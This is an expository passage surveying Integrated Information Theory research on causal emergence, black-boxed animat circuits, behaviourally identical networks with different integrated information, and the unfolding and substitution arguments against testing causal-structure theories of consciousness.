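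Tononi and colleagues accept that a detailed model of someone's neurons might predict the person's choice almost perfectly over a few seconds. They reply that prediction isn't causation. If two identical rows of dominoes start falling together, a domino falling in one row predicts the next fall in both rows but causes only the one in its own row. They also say that being free means having alternatives in mind, not having an open physical future, so someone with strong reasons should make the same choice again in the same circumstances.

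This addresses the worry about predictability, but the domino example doesn't answer the objection that neurons cause the action as well as predict it. If anything answers it, it is the premise that the neurons do not exist in their own right while they support an experience. The method for finding actual causes doesn't supply this premise. It assigns causes to feed-forward networks, and Tononi and colleagues allow that it would also identify a falling rock as the cause of a crushed car. They call such causes "extrinsic" because neither rocks nor cars exist for themselves, but that label comes from IIT's view of existence, not from the calculation.

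The method can challenge the assumption that only the smallest parts cause anything, since Albantakis and colleagues report an animat whose joint action has a cause only at a larger scale. But showing that a larger unit has causal strength does not show that its parts do not exist.

Yurchenko (2024), in *Integrated Information Theory 4.0 is both Weakly Panpsychist and Strongly Dualist*, objects that Tononi and colleagues' argument for free will assumes what it should prove, that consciousness has causal power. He also thinks that it gives every action two causes, one in the brain and one in the mind, and that this amounts to dualism. Tononi and colleagues' premises address the second objection, because on their view the neurons aren't a second cause. The charge of circularity is more serious. They say that the argument depends on IIT being right, so it is better described as a consequence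 of the theory than as a circular proof. But it gives someone who doubts IIT no independent reason to believe in free will.

A problem that arose with the animats also applies to people, because inputs and evolution shaped the internal states and wiring behind every action. Tononi and colleagues answer that people's free actions change their own brains. For example, someone who decides to study medicine alters the connections that will produce later decisions, and so becomes more responsible for them. They add that some physical indeterminism keeps the long-term future open, but they deny that chance makes any decision free. Their answer explains how responsibility could grow during a life, but the earliest decisions still come from a brain that the person did nothing to shape. The block-catching animats can't change themselves even this much, because their wiring stays fixed for life.

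## Finding the scale at which an agent's causes are strongest

The best block-catching animat has three hidden units, but building its brain as a circuit would take dozens of logic gates, which would switch several times for every step the animat takes. The descriptions in units and in gates are both accurate, but they have different transition probability matrices, so choosing between them can change how integrated the brain appears to be and what counts as the cause of its last movement. Researchers face the same choice with a real brain, which they can describe as synapses, neurons or groups of neurons, over a millisecond or a second.

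The grain of a description is the size of its units and the length of its time step. Scientists usually choose whichever grain is convenient. Under IIT, the system determines the grain, because the theory's exclusion rule applies to grains as well as borders. Of all the overlapping ways to divide a system into units and time steps, only the one with the most integrated information counts. Leung and Tsuchiya (2022), in *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*, add that IIT predicts that in conscious systems this maximum occurs at a grain larger than the smallest.

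Researchers use the term causal emergence for cases where an agent's causes are strongest at a grain larger than the smallest one. A reductionist would expect causes to always be strongest at the smallest grain, since it leaves nothing out.

### Averaging units or hiding them

Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, used a measure called effective information. The calculation sets a system to each of its *N* possible states equally often and measures how much each state narrows down the next one:

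EI = (1/*N*) Σₛ Σₛ′ p(*s*′ | *s*) · log₂ [ p(*s*′ | *s*) ÷ p(*s*′) ]

Here p(*s*′) is the probability of reaching *s*′, averaged over all the present states. Effective information is low if the system is noisy (one state can lead to several others) or degenerate (several states lead to the same one).

Suppose a system has four states. From any of the first three, it jumps at random to one of those three, while the fourth always leads to itself. Each of the first three states contributes log₂((1/3) ÷ (1/4)) = 0.415 bits and the fourth contributes log₂(1 ÷ (1/4)) = 2 bits, so the average, which is the system's effective information, is 0.81 bits. If we group the first three states into one, the system has two states, and each always leads to itself. The effective information rises to 1 bit because the grouped description leaves out the random jumps.

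Effective information doesn't measure whether a system is integrated, so Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues (2016) repeated the comparison with integrated information (Φ) in *Can the macro beat the micro?* The software package PyPhi includes an example of this kind, *Emergence (coarse-graining and blackboxing)*, in which four noisy units form two pairs. The network of pairs has a Φ of 0.597, higher than that of the network of single units.

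*Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example for IIT 4.0. Units A and B sit side by side above units C and D, and all four are off. A has a 5% chance of being on at the next step. That chance would rise by 1 percentage point if A were already on, by 10 points if B were on, and by 80 points if C and D were *both* on. The other three units follow the same rule with their own neighbours. The highest φₛ for any set of single units is 0.044, reached by the pairs AB and CD. All four units together have a φₛ of 0.020.

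A and B can be treated as one larger unit that is on only when both of them are on, and C and D can be grouped the same way. The two larger units have a φₛ of 1.004. This is an improvement because the larger units affect each other more reliably. Knowing that C is on does little to predict whether A will be on next, because D must be on too. But if the larger unit CD is on, AB has a 79% or 92% chance of being on next, depending on whether AB is already on. If CD is off, the chance is below 3%.

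These examples use coarse-graining, in which the state of a larger unit depends only on how many of its parts are on. This works well for parts that all do the same job, like the molecules in a gas, but it makes little sense for a neuron, whose parts do very different jobs. Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018), in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, therefore developed an alternative, black-boxing, in which a larger unit takes the state of its output at a particular moment. A neuron's synapses, cell body and axon hillock (where the axon begins) become one unit that either fires or doesn't.

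The rules for black boxes require every part of a box to contribute to the box's output, and no two boxes may share a part. The parts inside a box run freely between one large time step and the next, but they can affect other boxes only through the output.

Black-boxing can raise integrated information even when there is no noise to remove. Two gates deep inside different parts of a circuit may share no inputs or outputs, and so can't form a joint mechanism, while the boxes that contain them may share many.

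### A block-catcher built from 72 gates

In 2020, Albantakis and colleagues applied black-boxing to the animat that got 125 of 128 trials right. They implemented its two sensors, three hidden units and two motors with 72 simple logic gates, 43 of which belong to the hidden units A, B and C. The gates update four times for every update of the original animat. The researchers then calculated integrated information under IIT 3.0 at both grains, with A and C on, B off, both sensors off and the left motor on.

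| | 43 gates, one small update | A, B and C, four small updates |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms | 55 | 5 |
| Mechanisms with more than one unit | 12 | 2 |
| Average φ of a mechanism | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Φ of the system | 0.032 | 0.213 |

Each of the 43 gates is a mechanism by itself. Of the 12 joint mechanisms, 11 come from four gates in the second layer of box B, and the other comes from the input layer of box C. The rest of the wiring is too sparse for gates to constrain anything jointly.

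The small grain has far more causal structure in total. Multiplying the number of mechanisms by their average φ gives about 8.8 for the gates and 1.35 for the boxes. But Φ, which depends on the least damaging cut, is nearly seven times as high for the larger grain.

At both grains, the least damaging cut severs the same connection, from one of B's input gates to an AND gate in B's second layer. At the small grain, this affects only the mechanisms of those two gates. A gate further along still responds to its own inputs as before, and since a time step covers only one update, nothing else in the calculation changes.

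One large time step covers the whole route from the outputs of A and C, through the gates inside B, to B's output. The severed connection is part of that route, so cutting it weakens the influence of A and C on B and changes both what A specifies by itself and what joint mechanisms specify.

Albantakis and colleagues made the same cuts between individual gates at both grains. If they had cut only between boxes at the larger grain, they could have raised that grain's score by putting a weak connection inside a box, where no cut would reach it.

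However, the researchers built the larger units into the circuit. Evolution produced the logic of A, B and C, and the researchers then chose gates to carry it out, giving each box a single output. Other circuits could carry out the same logic and might have a different Φ at the small grain. So the result doesn't show that evolution favours brains with strong larger units, or that larger units would emerge in a circuit that nobody had divided into boxes.

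The researchers also compared only two grains. The three boxes had a higher Φ than the full set of 43 gates, but other groupings, perhaps of intermediate size, could have a higher Φ than either, and under IIT one of those would then count instead. Marshall and colleagues used a less demanding standard in 2018, treating each local maximum of Φ as a natural level at which to study a system. They found several such maxima in small networks, and stable ones in a simple model of how yeast cells divide. Albantakis describes small networks of this sort as proof-of-principle examples of causal emergence, and the 72-gate animat is best seen the same way.

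### What caused the move to the left

The animat moves left because its left motor is on and its right motor is off. Albantakis and colleagues looked for the causes of this action at both grains, using the method Juel and colleagues had applied to other block-catchers.

At the small grain, each motor's output is an AND gate with two inputs. The left gate is on, so its cause is both inputs (2 bits), while the right gate is off, so its cause is only one input (0.415 bits). The two gates share no inputs, so their joint state has no cause of its own. The gates explain why the left motor was on and why the right motor was off, but not why the two states occurred together.

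The larger grain gives a different account. On the previous large step, both sensors, A and B were off and C was on.

| Event | Cause at the larger grain | Strength in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Left motor on | one sensor off, A off, C on | 1.30 |
| Right motor off | A off | 0.25 |
| Left on and right off, jointly | the same sensor off, A off, C on | 0.35 |

(For the left motor, the same sensor together with B and C is an equally strong cause.) The joint event "move left" therefore has a cause of its own at this grain.

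The causes at the larger grain are weaker overall, adding up to 1.90 bits compared with 2.415 at the small grain. Each motor is itself a black box, and its behavior over four updates depends partly on the starting state of its internal gates. The analysis averages over those starting states, which makes the link from cause to effect less certain. The larger grain's advantage here is that it reveals an extra cause, even though the causes of the individual motors are weaker.

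The extra cause may come more from the longer time step than from the boxes. The two output gates depend on separate inputs one small update before the action, but both motors depend on A four updates before it. Analyzing individual gates four updates back might therefore also reveal a joint cause. Under IIT, this would still be a change of grain, because the grain includes the length of the time step, but the grouping of gates would matter less.

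Like Juel and colleagues, the team traced the causes of causes back through the gates to the start of the trial, 31 small updates earlier. After the first few updates, the total causal strength peaked every fourth update, when the trace reached the output gates of A, B and C. Each output gate feeds many gates in other boxes, so it contributes to the causes of many later events.

This method could be useful for finding candidates for larger units, since it doesn't require computing Φ or knowing where the boxes are. But the researchers designed this circuit so that every signal between boxes has to pass through one of a few output gates. The peaks therefore show that the method can recover a structure that was already known. A harder test would use a circuit that had evolved gate by gate.

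### A stricter rule for what counts as a unit

The method used for the 72-gate animat tests whether the whole system is integrated but not whether each larger unit is. In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall and colleagues argue that this was a mistake, because it allows two gates that don't interact to be counted as one unit. The earlier practice of cutting between individual gates reduced this problem, but it contradicted the idea that, from the system's own perspective, its units are the larger ones.

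Under their new rule, a larger unit can join a system only if its parts, taken as a system by themselves, have a positive φₛ that exceeds the φₛ of any system made from only some of those parts. They call such a unit "maximally irreducible within". Unlike a complex, it doesn't need a higher φₛ than larger or overlapping sets, because the aim is to maximise the integration of the whole system and not of each unit.

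An example with four noisy units shows what the rule excludes. Each unit has a φₛ of 0.024 by itself. Two unconnected units have a joint φₛ of zero, so they can't form a larger unit. Adding a very weak connection, which changes each unit's chance of turning on by 1 percentage point, raises the pair's φₛ to 0.005. The pair still doesn't qualify, because each unit has a higher φₛ alone. It does qualify when the connection changes the chance by 25 percentage points.

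Larger units must also have exactly two states. If they had more, the larger grain could include distinctions that belong to the small parts, and no cut could test them. No small part may have two roles, such as belonging to one unit while carrying signals between two others. The calculation replaces such indirect signals with noise. Within these limits, the units of one system can have different grains, and a unit may consist of intermediate units that have their own parts.

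The smallest system whose φₛ rises at a larger grain under the new rule has two units. Each is very likely to be on if both were on one step earlier, and very unlikely to be on otherwise. Grouping them into a single larger unit raises φₛ from 0.005 to 0.788, because the larger unit nearly always keeps its present state. A longer time step can never raise the φₛ of a single small unit, because the noise in its updates only accumulates.

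Under this rule, boxes A, B and C in the 72-gate animat may not be valid units. Albantakis and colleagues describe the wiring between the animat's gates as sparse, modular and feed-forward. If the gates inside each box form no loops, the box has a φₛ of zero when tested alone and is not a valid unit, whatever Φ the three boxes have together. In the 2026 paper's black-boxing example, the four small units inside each box do feed back to one another. Settling the question would require recomputing the animat's values under IIT 4.0, and the circuit may need extra feedback before its boxes qualify.

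The new framework doesn't make the search for the best grain any easier. For *n* parts observed over τ updates, the number of ways to define a two-state unit is

2^(2^(τ*n*)) − 2

A unit made of two parts can be defined in 14 ways over one update and 65,534 ways over two. For a unit of 14 gates over four updates, which is about the size of one box in the animat, the number of possible definitions has roughly 22 quadrillion digits. Building units up through intermediate ones reduces the number of options considerably, but an exhaustive search of the 72-gate circuit is still infeasible.

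### Does the gain come from how states are weighted?

All these comparisons set a system to each of its possible states equally often. At a larger scale, this means setting it to each large-scale state equally often, which can change how often the small-scale states occur. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that the probabilities of the large-scale states should follow from those of the small-scale ones.

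In the four-state example, this removes the gain completely. If each small state has a weight of 1/4, the group of three should have a weight of 3/4 and the remaining state 1/4. The larger grain then has an effective information of 0.81 bits, the same as the small grain. Grouping states can never add information if the weights carry over, a theorem known as the data processing inequality.

Defenders of causal emergence reply using Claude Shannon's theory of communication. A noisy telephone line has a capacity, the most information it can carry, and a sender reaches it only by choosing signals that suit the line. They argue that a causal system also has a capacity, and that a description at a larger grain can use more of it. The four-state system has a capacity of 1 bit, and weighting the states equally reaches that capacity at the larger grain but not at the smaller one.

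The small grain can also reach 1 bit, which weakens this reply. It does so if the system is set to its fourth state half the time and the other half is divided among the first three. So the larger grain has no more capacity than the small one. It gives a simpler rule for choosing interventions, but that makes its causes stronger only if equal weights have some special status.

Marshall and colleagues set the larger units to each of their states equally often, regardless of how this affects their smaller parts, because IIT's calculation is meant to capture what the units can do at their own scale. From the system's own perspective, a unit that is either on or off has two possible states, no matter how many arrangements of its parts produce each one. This reasoning follows from IIT's starting point, but someone who wants a general measure of causation has no obvious reason to accept it.

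*Emergence as the conversion of information* avoids the problem by using the same inputs at both grains. It compares single AND, OR and XOR gates with networks of simpler gates that compute the same function. A greater share of the information can still be synergistic at the larger grain, meaning that the inputs provide it only jointly. Changing the grain can therefore change the kind of information in a system even when the inputs stay the same.

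Aaronson's objection applies less to the animat result than to the coarse-graining examples. A black box takes the state of its output gate, so setting all 43 gates at random already turns each box on half the time. The weights are therefore the same at both grains, so the higher Φ must have another source, such as the longer time step.

### The reply from reductionism

Even an undisputed gain in Φ might not count against reductionism. *Integrated Information is not Causation* (Sánchez-Cañizares, 2023) examines a 2021 paper in which Grasso and colleagues claimed that IIT's causal analysis defeats causal reductionism. They took reductionism to be the view that once we know what causes each element of a system to do what it does, nothing is left for any further cause to do.

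Grasso and colleagues imagine a frog with two neurons, one that detects bugs on its left and one that detects bugs on its right. A large predator sets off both neurons at once, and the frog jumps over it and escapes. They also imagine two simpler frogs side by side, one that detects only bugs on the left and one that detects only bugs on the right. Faced with the predator, each jumps at what it takes to be a bug, and both escape by luck. Grasso and colleagues say that a reductionist sees the same two causes in both cases, and therefore misses the first frog's joint mechanism for detecting predators.

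Sánchez-Cañizares replies that reductionists don't have to hold this view. They believe in basic units and the interactions between them. The two neurons of the single frog interact with the rest of its body differently than the neurons of two separate frogs do with theirs, so a description of the basic units and their interactions already distinguishes the cases. Reductionists can also accept that causes act together. If a gate turns on only when its two inputs match, they can say that both inputs together made it turn on.

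This reply also applies to the 72-gate animat. Albantakis and colleagues calculated every value at the larger grain from the behaviour of the gates, so a reductionist can regard the higher Φ and the joint cause of "move left" as facts about how the gates are wired. The experiment refutes the claim that integrated information is always highest at the smallest grain, but it is compatible with the claim that all the causation occurs at the level of the gates.

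IIT's defenders answer, as they do in the debate about free will, that prediction isn't causation. They add that a reductionist can't explain why some grains seem to matter more than others. The animat gives this answer some support. Someone with a complete record of its 72 gates could predict its next move perfectly and still see no reason to group the gates into seven units or treat four updates as a natural time step. But a reductionist can use the same calculations to find those units and still regard them as only a helpful summary. Ruling that out requires accepting that the grain with the most integrated information is the one that really exists, and Sánchez-Cañizares objects that IIT assumes this instead of explaining it.

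He isn't a reductionist. He thinks something must explain why a system's parts are organised as they are, and he proposes a modern version of Aristotle's formal causes, in which the form of a whole helps select how its parts behave. He takes high integrated information to be a sign of such a cause, not the cause itself. The animat doesn't support adding formal causes, because the arrangement of its gates is fully explained by the researchers having arranged them.

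One can also believe in larger-scale causes without choosing a single winning grain. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) treats a system's scales as slices of one higher-dimensional object and asks which of them make a causal contribution of their own. An approach like this could attribute some of the animat's causation to the gates and the rest to the boxes. IIT can't divide causation this way because it uses the winning grain to determine what is conscious.

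## Systems that behave alike but are built differently

Other circuits could carry out the same logic as the 72 gates, perhaps with a different Φ. Several researchers have looked for such differences directly by calculating the integrated information of two systems that do the same thing with different wiring. Most of these pairs are proofs by construction, so one valid pair is enough to refute the claim that behaviour determines integrated information. But a pair can't show how common such systems are, and how much it proves depends on exactly what the two systems have in common.

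### Two animats with perfect scores

*A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) compares two brains that evolved to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Both animats got every trial right. In one brain, the connections between units run only forwards, from sensors to motors, and Φ is zero under IIT 3.0. In the other, two hidden units feed back to each other and form a complex.

"Feed-forward" has a loose meaning here, because the perfect brains without integration all had hidden units that fed back to themselves.

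The two animats in this pair share only their score. The perfect animats used a variety of strategies, so these two may reach the same block by different routes. The comparison therefore shows that success at a task doesn't determine integration, which was already clear from how often evolution found perfect solutions of both kinds.

An observer can always describe either animat as trying to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. In the essay, Albantakis asks whether this goal belongs to the animat or only to the description.

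One way to look for a goal inside the animat is to measure what its brain represents:

R = H(E : M | S)

One measure is the information that the brain's internal states M share with chosen features E of the environment, such as the size of a block, beyond what the sensors S already provide. A camera scores zero, because it only records its current input. Animats with ten hidden units reached about 0.6 bits in a similar task. Albantakis objects that an outside observer has to choose the features, and that a correlation doesn't show that the brain uses the information.

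Her own argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A goal can matter to a system only if mechanisms within the system specify it.
2. A set of mechanisms is a system in its own right, and not just in the eyes of an observer, only if it is integrated.
3. The feed-forward brain isn't integrated, so it contains nothing that could have a goal.

The integrated brain meets this condition, but Albantakis doesn't credit it with goals either. Its two hidden units can form at most three mechanisms, which might at best distinguish "this way" from "that way" and "same" from "different".

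The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which comes from IIT. Someone who thinks that having a goal just means reliably steering towards an outcome would say that both animats have the same goal, and nothing about the pair counts against that view.

### Unfolding a network over a fixed number of steps

A stricter comparison requires the same output for every possible sequence of inputs. Researchers can achieve this by unfolding a network, which means replacing a network that has feedback with a feed-forward one that gives the same outputs. (This has nothing to do with unfolding a cause-effect structure.)

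For example, suppose a brain has a sensor S and two hidden units, A and B. A turns on if S or B was on, and B copies A. While the sensor is off, A and B simply copy each other, so they form the two-unit loop that has a Φ of 1 under IIT 3.0. If the sensor turns on for one step, the signal keeps going round the loop, and A is on one step later, three steps later, five steps later and so on. If both units start off, then

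A(*t*) = S(*t*−1) OR S(*t*−3) OR S(*t*−5) OR …

This formula uses only sensor readings, so a network without a loop can compute it by storing past readings. In a row of units, the first copies the sensor, the second copies the first, and so on. An output unit then reads the sensor and every second unit in the row.

The new network needs four units in the row plus the output unit to respond to signals up to five steps old. It needs 34 plus the output unit, or 35 units in place of two, to match the loop throughout a 36-step trial. Its output is then the same as A's at every step, whatever the sensor does, and its Φ is zero because nothing feeds back. The match ends when a signal is 37 steps old, because the loop still responds to it but the row no longer holds it.

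The general method is to copy every unit once for each time step and connect each copy to the copies from the step before. A network of *n* units over *T* steps needs about *n* × *T* units. Copying the three hidden units of the best block-catcher this way takes 108 units for one trial, not counting whatever is needed to connect the right copies to the motors at the right time.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that every network with feedback has a feed-forward counterpart with zero integrated information and the same input-output law at any chosen horizon. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes an early example of such a pair, from Tononi and Koch, in which the feed-forward system also had more components than the one with feedback.

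If the twin always has more units, Φ might just reflect how efficiently a network performs its task.

### Twins of the same size

In *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, Hanson and Walker (2019) compare networks with feed-forward twins of the same size. A philosophical zombie behaves like a conscious being but has no experience. Their first example has two units, an AND gate and an OR gate, that each take input from both units. Each affects the other, and Hanson and Walker report that Φ is positive. In the twin, the first unit copies its own previous state, and the second turns on if either unit was on. No signal runs from the second unit to the first, so Φ is zero under IIT 3.0.

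| AND/OR network | Feed-forward twin |
|---|---|
| 00 → 00 | 00 → 00 |
| 11 → 11 | 01 → 01 |
| 01 → 01 | 11 → 11 |
| 10 → 01 | 10 → 11 |

In both networks, three states each lead back to themselves and the fourth leads to one of those three. If we rename the states, the two transition diagrams are identical.

To find the twin, Hanson and Walker divide the network's states into two equal groups, so that states in the same group always move to the same group. Here, 00 and 11 form one group, 01 and 10 form the other, and the network never leaves the group it starts in. The twin's first unit records the network's current group, so it needs no information from the second unit. The second unit records which member of the group the network is in and may depend on both units. A network of *n* units needs *n* such divisions, each splitting the previous groups in half.

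The second example has three units, two that turn on when their inputs match and one that turns on when its inputs differ. In its twin, one unit flips its own state at every step, a second keeps its state, and the third copies the second. The first unit has no connection to the other two. The twin can match the original because the original, from any starting state, settles within one step into alternating between two states.

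Not every network has a twin of the same size. Suppose A becomes "A XOR B" and B copies A. The state 00 then leads to itself, while 01, 10 and 11 cycle in that order. If we divide the four states into pairs, 00 is paired with one of the other three. At the next step 00 stays put and its partner moves to the other pair, so the division fails.

Hanson and Walker accept that some computations need feedback at a given size. For these, they rely on the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, which shows that any such machine can be broken down into simpler components that pass signals in one direction only. However, if every component must be a single on/off unit that can feed back only to itself, every repeating cycle has a length of 1, 2, 4, 8 or some other power of two. The twin of a machine that repeats every three steps for ever would therefore need a component with at least three states. Unfolding avoids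 this problem because it only has to match the original for a limited time.

As with the non-integrated animats, these zeros may not hold under IIT 4.0, because the twins contain units that feed back to themselves.

Hanson and Walker conclude that a measure of consciousness should give the same value to any two systems whose transition diagrams match. They ask what the integrated network could experience, as it passes through its states, that its twin does not. According to IIT, renaming the states matters because the names record which physical units are on, and therefore which other units those units can affect.

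### The same cycle from different parts

*Causal Composition* reports similar cases and draws the opposite conclusion. Albantakis and Tononi examined all 40,320 deterministic three-unit networks in which no two states lead to the same next state, focusing on those that pass through all eight states in a single cycle. In these networks, the present state predicts the next one perfectly, which gives 3 bits of information.

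The networks still varied in integration, and some scored zero. The simplified measure of integration adds up how much φ the mechanisms lose under the least damaging cut.

A binary counter is a simple example of a network that scores zero. Its first unit flips at every step, its second flips if the first was on, and its third flips if the first two were on. The counter visits all eight states, but no signal runs back from the third unit to the other two.

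Albantakis and Tononi also compared each of the 40,320 networks with the network that goes through the same states in reverse order. More than half of these pairs differed in integration, in the total φ of their mechanisms, or in both, so reversing the order of a network's states usually requires building the network differently.

They then tested such a network as part of an agent. They connected three units to a fourth that served as the environment, then swapped the three units for others with the same transition diagram. The new agent responded differently to its environment. To restore the original sequence of states, they had to change the environment as well.

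The copying loop from the unfolding example helps to explain this. Suppose a new unit U is on whenever A and B differ, and a new unit V always has the same state as A. With the sensor off, U never changes, and V flips at each step if U is on. The pair UV therefore has the same transition diagram as the loop, and V gives the same output as A, without any signal from V to U. But when the sensor is on, A must turn on regardless of B's state. To keep tracking whether A and B differ, U must then take the opposite of V's last state, which requires a connection from V to U and so brings back the feedback.

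Matching all of two systems' state transitions is in one way less demanding than matching their inputs and outputs. Hanson and Walker's networks receive no input except the passage of time. Each network and its twin go through equivalent sequences of states, but they might behave differently if they were given sensors and motors.

### A parity network and a copying chain

He and colleagues describe two systems that each have an input and an output and still differ in integration. One is a network of four noisy parity units with feedback, which has 0.28 bits of integrated information on a system-level measure like IIT 4.0's φₛ. The other is a feed-forward chain with 0 bits. If an experimenter sets the input unit and reads the output two steps later, the output probabilities are exactly the same in both systems.

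A parity unit turns on when an odd number of its inputs are on. The easiest example to follow is a network without noise, in which each of four units takes the parity of the other three and unit 1 serves as both input and output. If only unit 1 is on, the next state has unit 1 off and the other three on, and the network then returns to its original state.

Whatever the starting state, unit 1 returns to its original state after two steps. It then holds the parity of what units 2, 3 and 4 held after one step. Unit 1's original state went into all three of those, and counting it three times has the same effect on parity as counting it once. The original states of units 2, 3 and 4 each went into two of them, so they cancel. A chain produces the same result by copying the input to a middle unit and then to the output.

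With noise, the reliability of the units has to be adjusted. For example, suppose each parity unit gives the right answer 90% of the time. Errors in four unit updates can affect the output (three after one step and one after two), so it matches the input with probability

(1 + 0.8⁴) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.70

where 0.8 is the chance of a right answer minus the chance of a wrong one. Only two updates matter in the chain, so its units must be less reliable. If they are right 82% of the time, the probability is (1 + 0.64²) ÷ 2, which is the same.

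The match fails at delays of one and three steps. In this wiring, the parity network's output at those delays depends on the starting states of units 2, 3 and 4 together, while the chain's output depends on at most one unit. Someone who can set only the input would have to wait until the fourth step to tell the networks apart. By then the input's state has reappeared in the parity network, with more errors, but a four-unit chain without loops no longer holds it.

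Recording from inside the network is quicker. He and colleagues calculate that recordings from one interior unit would favour the right network by odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Recording all four units would take about four trials to reach the same odds. Experiments limited to the input and the two-step output would never settle the question.

### A computer that simulates four units

In the pairs so far, the non-integrated system was designed to copy one particular network. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, instead used a basic stored-program computer. They built it from on/off units so that they could analyse it the same way as the network it simulates.

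According to the summary in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), the target, PQRS, has four deterministic units and a Φ of 391.25 under IIT 4.0. The computer always produces the same output as PQRS, but it has 117 units and a Φ below 6.

Four units can reach such a high value because they can have thousands of relations, all of which count towards Φ in this version. The computer has 29 times as many units, but its architecture is more feed-forward. Albantakis describes its cause-effect structure as fundamentally different from that of its target. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains that, under IIT, a computer as a whole would probably not be a single causal entity and would break down into many parts with little causal structure of their own.

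Findlay and colleagues conclude that their result doesn't depend on what the simulated system does. A stored-program computer holds its instructions as states of its memory, so a programmer can make it simulate another network without rewiring the computer. An unfolded network, by contrast, works only for the system it was designed to replace.

Findlay and colleagues call the two systems functionally equivalent, but Chandaria and colleagues point out that they match only in their inputs and outputs. PQRS and the computer reach those outputs by different algorithms. Findlay and colleagues contrast their result with computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. But a functionalist who thinks the algorithm matters can agree that the computer might lack something PQRS has, without accepting that Φ measures it.

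Findlay and colleagues extend their conclusion to people, saying that under IIT a computer could simulate someone's behaviour, and possibly even the neurons in their brain, without having their experience. Tononi and Koch had earlier argued for this by analogy. A computer that simulates a giant star doesn't bend space-time, because it doesn't have the star's mass, and they think consciousness is likewise an intrinsic property. But a computer that simulates a pocket calculator really does add numbers. The PQRS example gives exact values for one case, but it doesn't show whether consciousness is more like mass or addition.

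*What we are is more than what we do* allows that an artificial brain would be conscious if its hardware had a causal structure very similar to that of a natural brain, so its argument isn't about silicon as such.

### What follows from the pairs

| Pair | What matches | What differs | Integrated information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two evolved animats | score on the task | wiring, and possibly movements | positive and 0 (IIT 3.0) |
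| Copying loop with a sensor, and its unfolded twin | every output for every input sequence, for 36 steps | 2 units against 35; later outputs | 1 (sensor off) and 0 (IIT 3.0) |
| AND/OR network and its twin | all state transitions, after renaming | wiring, and which units are on | positive and 0 (IIT 3.0) |
| Three-unit networks with one eight-state cycle | all state transitions, after renaming | wiring, and which units are on | from 0 upwards (simplified measure) |
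| Parity network and chain | output two steps after the input | interior states; outputs at other delays | 0.28 and 0 bits (φₛ-type measure) |
| PQRS and the computer | all outputs | algorithm; 4 units against 117 | 391.25 and below 6 (IIT 4.0) |

No formula could calculate integrated information from anything in the second column. In this sense the measures are independent of behaviour, which follows from their definitions whether or not IIT is correct.

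People disagree about whether it is a strength of IIT that two systems can behave alike but differ in Φ. *What we are is more than what we do* takes such cases to mean that consciousness depends on what a system is, not what it does. Hanson and Walker think they reveal a defect in Φ. People also dispute whether they make IIT untestable.

These pairs can't show that Φ tracks experience, because many other measures also differ between systems that behave alike. The AND/OR network has four connections and its twin has three, for example, but nobody would conclude that the number of connections measures consciousness. To favour Φ over such a measure, researchers would need independent evidence of which member of a pair is conscious. These systems provide none, and the only reason to call PQRS more conscious than the computer is its higher Φ.

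## The dispute over whether causal-structure theories can be tested

If two systems behave identically but only one has any integrated information, an experimenter who studies only their behaviour can't tell which. Critics argue from this that IIT is either false or untestable. Its defenders reply that the argument takes too narrow a view of evidence and would rule out most other theories of consciousness too.

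### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, target what they call causal structure theories, which hold that a system is conscious if its parts interact in the right way. IIT is one example. Another is Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, according to which the first sweep of signals through the visual system is unconscious and experience begins when higher areas send signals back to lower ones. The argument has four premises:

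1. Science relies on physical measurements, which in consciousness research are based on people's reports.
2. For every network with feedback, there is a feed-forward network with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
3. If two systems have the same input-output function, no experiment can tell them apart without measuring their internal workings.
4. Researchers can't assume from the start that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the link between the two is what they are trying to discover.

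If supporters of a theory that ties consciousness to feedback accept that the feed-forward network could be conscious, the theory is false. If they insist that the network isn't conscious, no experiment can support that claim, and their only reason for it is the theory itself.

The second premise relies on theorems showing that both kinds of network can approximate any input-output function as closely as one likes. Doerig and colleagues add that stimulating a brain with electrodes doesn't avoid the problem, because they count the stimulation as another input.

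In their main example, surgeons replace the parts of a woman's brain that process sound with a feed-forward implant that produces the same outgoing spikes from the same incoming ones. The rest of her brain receives the same input as before, so she still says she hears the rain and enjoys it. Causal structure theorists must either accept that she still hears or say that her hearing has changed in a way no test could reveal.

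A designer can also raise a system's Φ without changing what the system does, by inserting a device with high Φ into a feed-forward network and then adding layers that undo the device's effect on the signal. With the right device, the system could even report seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it is smelling ham.

Doerig and colleagues accept that Φ may be a good marker of consciousness in people. The skull limits the brain's size, and networks with feedback usually need fewer neurons, so a waking brain is likely to be highly integrated. The evolution experiments, in which integration became more common as memory demands grew, fit this explanation. But a correlation between integration and consciousness that arises this way doesn't show that consciousness is integration.

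### The substitution argument

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that the problem has little to do with feedback. On their account, every test of a theory of consciousness compares a prediction with an inference. The experimenter uses internal data, such as a brain scan, to work out which experiences the theory predicts, and uses reports or other behaviour to infer which experience actually occurred. If *o* is the data from one trial, the theory fails on that trial when

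inf(*o*) ∉ pred(*o*)

which means that the inferred experience is not among the predicted ones.

If a second system gives the same reports, the experimenter must infer the same experience for both systems. But its internal data may be so different that the theory's predictions for the two have nothing in common, and then the inference can't match both predictions. For example, an experimenter who treats an animat's movements as its reports must infer the same thing about an animat with a loop and its unfolded twin. IIT 3.0 gives positive Φ to the first and zero to the second, so the inference must conflict with the theory for at least one of them.

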